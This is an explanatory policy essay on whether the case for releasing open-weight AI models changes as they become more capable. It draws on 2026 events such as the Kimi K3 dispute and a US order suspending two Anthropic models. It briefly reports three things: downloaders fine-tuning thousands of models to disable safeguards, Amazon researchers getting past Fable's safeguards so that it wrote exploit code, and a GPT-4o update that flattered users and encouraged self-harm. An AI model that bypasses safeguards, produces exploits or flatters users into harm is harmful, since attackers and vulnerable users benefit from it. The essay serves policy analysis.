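# How the case for open-weight AI models changes as models become more capable

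## What open weights are and how an argument can depend on capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares weights to dials. During training, an algorithm turns billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text, and their final settings hold much of what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers, and everyone else uses the model through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat application.

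Supporters of publishing weights say that it lets others check research, keeps data private, spreads power and helps defenders. Critics worry about misuse that nobody can monitor. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an early overview that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening later ones that could do more harm. For them, the case for release depends on how capable the model is. But that case includes many separate arguments, which need not all change in the same way as models become more capable.

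### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, data and code, and with no restrictions on use. The big change comes partway through the list, when the weights become available for download.

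When a developer does not release a model's weights, customers send requests to the model and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but only through an interface the developer controls. Someone with the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, train it on whatever they like, study the numbers inside it as it runs, and share the altered version.

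People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Many companies also use separate programs to filter out harmful questions and answers, and a downloader can leave these switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

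Anyone may download an open-weight model, but few people can run the largest ones themselves. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, filled 1.56 terabytes on the day they appeared. That is too much for a home computer, so most people will use such a model through a hosting company, and Willison found seven already offering it. Tse and colleagues infer that the danger of the largest open models being repurposed for harm comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can afford the computing power and expertise.

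"Open weight" also doesn't mean "open source". Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and code, and many attach conditions. K3's licence requires a business to make a separate agreement if it sells access to hosted models and its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Such a licence restrains companies that want to avoid being sued, but does little to stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

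The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, check who they are, close an abuser's account, make anyone install an improved safeguard, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it published the model with open weights and people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

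A more drastic case came in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on 12 June and thought it was a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and Anthropic had by then added guardrails that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. If the models' weights had been open, neither the shutdown nor the new guardrails could have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

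Hosting sites can delete a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can still find someone who kept a copy. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't undo the release.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round its safeguards, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate the jailbreaks that work. On this account, monitoring is a second defence for when refusals and filters fail. Releasing a model's weights openly weakens the refusals and filters and removes the monitoring.

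### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as the largest open-weight language model available. Moonshot said it would release the weights by 27 July. The model performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Four days after the announcement, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that some US officials were again pressing for restrictions on Chinese open models, after colleagues had blocked several attempts the year before. The blocked proposals included adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and an executive order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

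Administration officials then defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

NVIDIA's open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. Its 25 initial signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from a large supply of free models. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 2 August the letter had 235 corporate signatories,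 according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply denying that the company had ever advocated a ban and setting out the measures it supported. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). In early August the White House completed a voluntary scheme under which companies submit closed models for government review. The scheme excluded open models, and Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration had not yet decided how to treat Chinese ones.

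The letter's signatories and Anthropic, in its reply, both acknowledge that releasing weights is irreversible because the original developer can no longer control them. Amodei also calls open-weight models a public good, as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. That condition is narrower than it may sound, because a model can become more capable without changing whether it meets the condition.

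### Three meanings of "more capable"

People who say that open models have become more capable may mean any of three things. The first is the capability level, which is what a model can do regardless of what other models can do. The second is the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model reaching it. The third is having a dangerous capability, which is a specific ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as exploiting software or helping to make a pathogen.

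The overall capability of open models, their lag behind closed models, and their specific skills can change independently. If open and closed models improve at the same pace, open models become more capable but the lag stays the same. If closed development slows down, the lag shrinks even though open models are improving no faster than before. A model can also do very well on general tests while lacking the particular skill that worries a security agency.

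Kimi K3 compares much better with leading American models on the benchmarks its developer published than on government tests of hacking. On Moonshot's published benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Fable 5. The British government's AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to see how far it could turn each one into a working attack. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models in the comparison did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest American models to step 28.5.

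So K3 was near the frontier in general but well behind it at hacking. It was still better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model; GLM-5.2, the previous best, averaged step 11 on the same network. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, though the network had no active defenders and a deliberately planted route in. Somebody has to decide whether that success rate is high enough to count as having the dangerous capability. The British institute had also found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity narrowed during 2026, as Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* shortly after K3's debut.

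### Fixed levels and the moving frontier

Which meaning matters depends on the goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of goal. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid.

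The two differ because the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls steeply once some developer has reached it. As an invented example, if that cost fell to a third every year, a level that first cost $100 million would cost about $410,000 five years later. Toner remarks that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

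Controls on advanced chips can therefore help limit who develops frontier models, because a frontier developer may need hundreds of thousands of chips and a purchase that large is hard to hide. They cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

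Toner still takes the danger seriously, and criticises supporters of open models whose argument stops at the claim that permanent restriction looks hopeless. Toner proposes preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time before a dangerous capability spreads. This argument covers misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

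The distinction applies to arguments for open weights as much as to policies. A claim that open models restrain the leading companies depends on how far those models lag behind the frontier. A claim that no open model can help a novice make a pathogen is about a fixed level of capability. It becomes false once one published model passes that level, and it stays false because nobody can withdraw the model. A model could also pass such a level after its release. Toner raises the possibility that someone will find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

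### A test for dependence

An argument depends on capability if making models more capable, with everything else held equal, would make any of its premises less true or change the size of the benefit. The factors held equal are the law, the state of society's defences, the number of people with suitable hardware, and the lag.

If open models improve while closed ones don't, the lag between them shrinks, so the test changes both capability and lag. It is cleaner to raise the capability of open and closed models together, keeping the lag equal, and then to shorten the lag in a separate test at a single capability level.

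As models become more capable, an argument about open weights may stay equally strong, grow stronger, level off, or weaken. An argument based on how little it costs to copy a file stays equally strong, because the cost is close to nothing whether the file holds a weak model or a strong one. An argument based on savings may grow stronger, because a model that can do more kinds of paid work saves its users more money. An argument based on a single task may level off. For example, a clinic that wants its letters translated gains a great deal from the first model that translates accurately and very little from the next one. An argument weakens if it relies on a premise that is true of weak models but becomes false for stronger ones, as "this model cannot help anyone attack a power grid" would.

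A little notation keeps the bookkeeping straight. Let V(c) be the net value of publishing a model at capability level c. Then

V(c) = B(c) - M(c)

where B(c) is the benefit of publishing it and M(c) is the marginal harm, meaning the harm that publication adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. B needs the same discipline as M. If a closed model would have brought a benefit anyway, open weights deserve no credit for it.

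The benefit of publishing a model's weights can grow with capability and still be outweighed by the harm. Suppose publishing one model has a benefit of 10 and a marginal harm of 2, measured in the same unit, so that V is 8. If a stronger model has a benefit of 15 and a marginal harm of 25, V is -10, and publishing it would be a mistake. But if stronger models help defenders more than attackers, M may fall as c rises, and V then rises faster than B. Showing that a benefit or a harm grows is therefore never enough to settle whether to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reasons similarly when it says that benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous".

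The formula organises the considerations, but nobody can fill in the numbers, because benefits to research and a small chance of a pandemic have no common unit. A single value of c also hides the unevenness seen in K3. M depends on the date as well as the model, because closed models and defences keep changing. A model that would be reckless to publish this year might add almost nothing to what people can already do if it were published in three years.

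The main arguments for open weights each rest on a premise that the test can probe.

| Argument for open weights | Premise it rests on |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Researchers can rerun a study on exactly the same model later |
| Privacy | Users can run the model without sending their data to anyone else |
| Continuity of access | No supplier or government can withdraw or alter a copy that a user already holds |
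| Innovation and lower cost | Many people adapting a model freely produce value that paying customers of a closed model would not |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers with the weights find and fix flaws that the developer would miss |
| Less concentrated power | Open models are good enough, and cheap enough to run, to restrain the owners of closed ones |
| Low added risk | Closed models and existing tools already give attackers most of what a release would give them |
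| Futility of restriction | Someone else will soon make the same capability available anyway |
| Adaptation | Society can put defences in place before a dangerous capability spreads widely |
| Defence | When both sides have the same model, defenders gain at least as much as attackers |

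## Reproducibility, privacy and continuity of access

Reproducibility, privacy and continuity of access all come from having a copy of the weights on a machine the developer doesn't control. Copying a strong model works the same way as copying a weak one, so capability should affect these arguments less than any others. Supporters often make these arguments together. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an AI company that signed July's open letter, compares using a closed model to renting and having an open one to owning.

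### Repeating an experiment

To check a published result, a second researcher needs to repeat the experiment. If the experiment used a language model, the researcher needs the same version, because a different one may give different answers. Downloaded weights stay the same unless the person holding them alters them, so anyone with the same file and a powerful enough computer can run the original model years later, regardless of how capable it is.

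*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that the provider of a closed model may change the model, or the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, without announcing it. Providers also retire old versions, partly because keeping each one running costs money.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how the retirement of closed models affects research into language technology. It identified every model used in 74,029 papers published since 2018 and compared the closed ones with the providers' lists of retirement dates. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that had been marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3% on at least one that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model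 they used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so even a provider willing to restore an old model would often not know which one a paper had used.

Model retirement can also make biomedical research harder to reproduce. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 uses of named models in biomedical papers. In about 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Peer review can take up much of the time a model is available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 sixteen months after releasing it, and a third of the papers that used it were published after its retirement.

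These figures count experiments that nobody can rerun, but it may still be possible to check their findings in other ways. If a paper claims that language models in general behave a certain way, trying a different model may be a better test than repeating the original experiment. Being unable to rerun an experiment matters most when the claim is about a particular model, or when someone suspects that the original researchers made a mistake.

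Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a repeatable experiment. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used eight open models through a commercial host and asked each several times to list the rules and conditions in the same prompts. The runs agreed perfectly for only 28% of the combinations of model and prompt. Within ten weeks the host had withdrawn four of the models, so nobody could repeat the study as designed. A researcher with downloaded copies could at least have kept using the same models. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend that authors deposit the weights in a permanent archive with the paper.

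Other researchers also need to be able to run the copy. Most research on open models uses small ones, and the median model in Dong and colleagues' audit had eight billion weights. Use of models with more than 70 billion weights was concentrated in fewer institutions. The strongest open models tend to be the largest, so a laboratory that can easily rerun a study on a small model may have no machine with enough memory for Kimi K3.

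Even a perfect copy of a model's weights lets researchers answer only some scientific questions. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that a model published without its training data and code is only "open distribution". With the weights alone, researchers can repeat an experiment on the finished model, but they can't trace how the training data shaped its cultural assumptions or retrain it to see whether it comes out the same. Landay wants universities to build fully open models, which would bring work to institutions like Stanford. A few already exist, including the OLMo models, which the research institute AI2 has published with their data, their code and copies saved at intervals during training.

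### Keeping data private

Open-weight models can keep a user's data private. Anyone who uses a closed model over the internet sends their documents to a company's servers and has to trust its promises about storing and reading them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine doesn't have to send anything. Using the model through a hosting company removes this benefit, because that company receives the data, and a badly secured office computer can leak it too. Whether the data stays on the user's machine doesn't depend on how good the model is.

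In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya says it often finds closed models better for general analysis and drafting, but uses open ones where data can't leave its systems, as with legally privileged material. Viggh and Tsagaratos go further in *Securing Intelligence* (2026), arguing for cutting some AI systems off from outside networks altogether.

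Closed providers could once meet much of this demand by contract. Some customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider kept no record of their conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule to its most capable models on every platform, so customers who wanted nothing kept had to stay with earlier models. Using another company's cloud didn't avoid the requirement, because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only to customers who agreed to share data with the model provider.

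Anthropic announced a softer rule in September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Business customers would be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, as The Stack reported, though Anthropic's systems would still monitor them for misuse. The new system was due later in the autumn. Until then, eligible businesses could use Fable without Anthropic keeping any of their data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic customers without special authorisation still had to accept 30 days of retention, according to the company's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

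Anthropic wants these records because Fable is capable enough to be worth misusing. The most capable closed models may therefore offer less privacy than their predecessors, which makes a local copy more attractive. But the privacy that keeps a client's file from the provider would also hide the preparation of an attack.

### Keeping access

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't alter that copy, raise its price or withdraw it. The user still needs a working machine and a legal right to use the model, and isn't guaranteed access to the developer's next model, which may be closed. The protection against withdrawal doesn't depend on how new or capable the model is.

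The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how suddenly users can lose access to a closed model. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

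The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The government did not make it public, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. That included its own foreign employees in the United States.

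The department had often sent such private letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order.

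Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its other models stayed available.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. According to Digital Policy Alert, a technology policy tracker, the department ended the order on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

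When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a program that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable within their normal allowance only until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic did not connect the payment terms with the order, but the provider of a closed model can set both its price and what it will do.

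This is good evidence that a government can take a closed model away from people who have done nothing wrong, in a single evening. The damage was limited because the order lasted 18 days, the models had been out for only three days when it arrived, and customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. An open model wouldn't have replaced Fable, either. Even Kimi K3, released a month later, trailed it on general tests. Downloaded models protect access only to what open models can already do, so they offer better protection when open models are only a short time behind closed ones.

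Open weights also have a drawback in a case like this, because attackers could keep using their copies of a model that the government had good reason to withdraw, just as other users could keep theirs after a mistaken order. The government acted because it believed that Fable's safeguards had a dangerous hole. Anthropic disagreed, and said that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If the government had been right, though, the ability to withdraw the model would have been very valuable. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

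### Whether capability makes any difference

So the premises hold for weak and strong models alike, except that very large models are harder to run. But the size of the benefit can still depend on capability, and here reproducibility differs from privacy and continuity of access.

Rerunning a study to check its result is about as useful when the study used a weak model as when it used a strong one, though better models may attract more studies. In Wolfrath and colleagues' sample, mentions of models rose from 9 in 2022 to 4,570 in 2025, but availability and fashion probably explain some of that increase.

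Running a model locally does little for privacy until the model can do the job. If a hospital's own model can't extract the findings from a radiology report, the hospital has to do the work by hand or send the report elsewhere. Wolfrath and colleagues cite research in which open models were competitive with closed ones at this task. Once a local model is good enough, the privacy benefit may keep growing as the model improves, because people can give it more information. An agent that manages a company's accounts may have access to all its payments and contracts, far more than the single document a spell-checker processes.

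The argument from continuity probably also grows stronger as models become more capable. Losing a chatbot that suggests recipes is a nuisance, but losing a system that runs a hospital's appointments could stop the hospital's work. The evidence that both arguments grow stronger is indirect, and they may not do so for a user with one simple task. Still, people probably have more at stake with a model they rely on every day than with one they barely use.

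The description "independent of capability" is therefore accurate for the premises of all three arguments, but it understates two of the benefits, which grow as models improve. This growth does not necessarily strengthen the case for open release, because some of the benefits may be available without it and the harm can grow too.

### Getting the benefits another way

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers can pursue many of the aims of open release in less risky ways. They thought openness had done more good than harm so far, but expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

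They suggest that a developer could give vetted researchers a special interface for fine-tuning a closed model more freely than ordinary customers can. It could also have outside experts audit the model. Another option is a "gated download", in which approved people receive the weights to run on their own hardware, with a unique fingerprint in each copy where possible. Or the developer could release a series of increasingly powerful versions through an interface and watch how people use each one before releasing the next.

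Seger and colleagues proposed alternatives to open release with outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control of AI in mind. They were not considering privacy or continuity of access, but their reasoning extends to both, as well as to reproducibility. They admit that their alternatives may not "cover all losses".

A gated download would let an approved team repeat an experiment, but it would not help a sceptical researcher whom the developer turned down. Seger and colleagues worry that developers will favour people who serve their commercial interests, and suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access.

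Audits are less useful for reproducibility. American government researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes, which shows that outsiders can examine a closed model. But an outside laboratory can't repeat their tests on the earlier version, and Anthropic's announcement gives their verdict in one sentence.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that researchers who use a closed model also run at least one open model, so that part of the study can still be repeated if the closed model is withdrawn. Dong and colleagues suggest naming an open substitute or publishing the closed model's raw answers, which would let readers check the analysis but not ask the model new questions.

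Researchers who need an open model for comparison can often use one that is already available, because it need not be new or especially strong. This weakens the reproducibility case for releasing the weights of the next, more capable model. The exception is research on abilities that only the newest models have.

For privacy, the best alternative to open weights is to run a closed model on the customer's own premises. In 2026 Google Cloud was offering Gemini models on machines inside customers' data centres, including some with no outside connection. When Google announced the arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing similar for their latest models.

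Private hosting can also provide some continuity. Google says it can't remotely shut down the disconnected version, according to DataCentreNews UK. The connected version still relies on software that Google manages. Even customers using the disconnected version depend on Google for newer models, and a future export order might stop Google from supplying those models.

A bank or a ministry could therefore get most of the privacy and much of the continuity without open weights. A village clinic or a student probably couldn't, because the arrangement requires suitable hardware and a contract with Google. Mishcon de Reya relies on open models for some work, but it thinks access graded by purpose, with real accountability, would suit regulated professionals better than a choice between unrestricted local models and closed ones that a vendor can downgrade without notice.

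None of these arrangements serves people who have not been vetted or whom nobody wants as customers. Open weights reach dissidents and unknown researchers with no institution behind them, who have poor alternatives. Open weights also reach people planning attacks, whom vetting would rightly exclude.

### Why a constant benefit doesn't settle the question

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reproducibility, privacy and continuity are together worth 10 for each model a developer publishes, and that private hosting and access for researchers could provide 6 of that without publication. Publishing the weights then adds only 4. The table subtracts three possible levels of added harm from each figure.

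| Harm added by publishing | Net value if the full benefit of 10 counts | Net value if only 4 counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | -1 |
| 20 | -10 | -16 |

If the full benefit of publishing a model is 10, publishing is worthwhile when the added harm is 1 or 5, and a mistake when it is 20. The benefit stays the same because a researcher who needs a fixed copy needs it just as much when the model is dangerous. Anyone defending publication in the last case has to show that the harm is less than 20, and more evidence about retired models or leaked files won't show that.

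## Whether the benefits grow with capability

Savings and innovation, unlike reproducibility, privacy and continuity, come from what the model can do, so supporters can reasonably expect these two benefits to grow as models improve. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much it would add to the open models people already have, and each new release can add less than the one before even while the total benefit of open weights keeps growing.

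### Every job has its own threshold

The benefit might rise steadily with capability, jump when a model becomes good enough for some job, or level off once models can do most of the jobs people want done. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each customer pays for a model only if it meets that customer's minimum quality. This assumption can produce all three curves, because each customer's benefit jumps when a model meets their minimum, and the shape of the total depends on how the minimums are spread across customers.

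The same idea works for open weights if jobs take the place of customers:

B(c) = the sum of v over all jobs whose threshold is at or below c

Here v is the amount that open weights add for one job. The table shows B(c) for 100 invented jobs, each with v = 1.

| Capability level | Thresholds spread evenly | Thresholds bunched at level 3 | Thresholds mostly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 70 |
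| 2 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 85 | 95 |
| 4 | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If people already have an open level 3 model, publishing a level 4 model adds 20 when the thresholds are evenly spread, 10 when they cluster at level 3, and 3 when most are low.

The value that open weights add is easy to overstate. If a closed model does a job for $10 and an open one does it equally well for $4, open weights add $6, however valuable the job is. They add more if the user needs to adapt the model in ways the closed provider doesn't allow, or if the job wasn't worth doing at $10. People also think of new uses once a model can handle them, so benefits that seem to have levelled off may start rising again.

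### Evidence from adoption

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst Stephen O'Grady, argues that the benefits of open models jump when the models reach a certain level of capability. O'Grady says closed models became massively more useful in November 2025, starting with a new version of Anthropic's Opus. After that, O'Grady thinks the key question is when open models reach the same level and become "good enough", even if they never catch the leaders. O'Grady argues that they did so with Kimi K3, or in April 2026 on a looser definition.

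K3 was still well behind on some tests. On the Vals Index, which measures practical work by AI agents, Opus 5 came first and K3 tenth. O'Grady doesn't think this matters for many tasks. That is plausible, but O'Grady treats a whole industry as having the same threshold for a good enough model. A company that needs an agent to work unsupervised for hours may need a much more capable model than a company that wants its emails sorted.

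*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined the use of open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter produced the study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed July's open letter. The data covered more than 100 trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process, and open models' share of them reached about a third by late 2025. That share rose sharply around strong releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The gains outlasted the first few weeks, so people were probably doing more than trying out the new models.

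The same study found groups of early users who stayed with a model long after newer ones appeared. About 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, a much higher share than among those who joined later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had found the first model able to do a job they cared about. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, never attracted such a group, and DeepSeek's models struggled to, although some of their users left and came back. If that explanation is right, closed models are often the first to make new tasks possible, and open models later do the same tasks more cheaply.

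By mid-2026 open models had spread much further. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63%. But OpenRouter handled only about 2% of the world's AI usage, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), and its customers chose a service that makes switching easy.

In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a report on a congressional investigation into how companies use these models. The committee's Republican chairman and the chairman of the Select Committee on China, who wrote the report, want American companies to stop depending on Chinese AI, but they concede that the models spread because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

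Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It thought replacing one of them could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

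That last detail suggests that DoorDash would lose little if most of these models disappeared, because other models could do the same work. It may still save a lot by having them. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so figures for customer spending on AI can leave out almost all of this benefit.

### Savings that customers leave unclaimed

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated the savings from open models in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Frank Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter. The study combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with scores on public benchmarks. On average, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Yet they handled only about 20% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue.

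Nagle and Yue then looked for customers using a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. They calculated that if all those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, and customers across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. Other ways of estimating the market's size and the amount of switching gave savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

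Either customers were wasting a lot of money, or they wanted something that price and benchmark scores don't capture. Nagle and Yue suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models may explain their choices, but say their data can't separate these factors. The estimate leaves out the value of fine-tuning and of the knowledge that open models spread, so the full benefit could be larger than $24.8 billion. It could also be much smaller if customers had good reasons to stay with closed models.

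The savings also shrink if nobody releases better open models, because closed providers cut their prices for older levels of capability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model at least as good that cost $0.10 by early 2026. Once a closed model is that cheap, an open one can't save users much on the same job. Prices for the most advanced models have not followed this decline, so an open model that can replace one of them can save users more.

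Competition from open models probably helped lower prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, and attributes this to a price war started by DeepSeek and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Even people who have never used an open model may therefore have benefited. It is hard to tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway, since OpenAI and Google were also competing with each other.

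### Where better models still matter

On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work. Amazon (2026) tested it on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Amazon has a reason to make Ergo look good, because it sells access to the model through its cloud business, but its published results include several tests on which Ergo did badly.

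| Test, with scores out of 100 | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, GDPval-AA | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Public coding test, DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's own software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| Scientific computing, Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

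On GDPval-AA, all 13 models that Amazon compared scored between 78.7 and 90.8. They included NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which solved only 4.1% of Amazon's software engineering tasks. Better models now seem to add little for the kind of work in GDPval-AA, though the test may also be too easy to separate good work from excellent work. In very long tasks and scientific computing, open models can still do little of the work, and one that matched Opus 5.5 would be able to do much more.

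The results also give a reason to doubt the $24.8 billion estimate. Ergo is cheaper than Opus 5.5 and scored higher on DeepSWE, so Nagle and Yue's method would count a company that pays for Opus as wasting its money. But Opus solved 20 percentage points more of the coding tasks that neither developer could have trained on, and a company paying for Opus may have noticed that difference.

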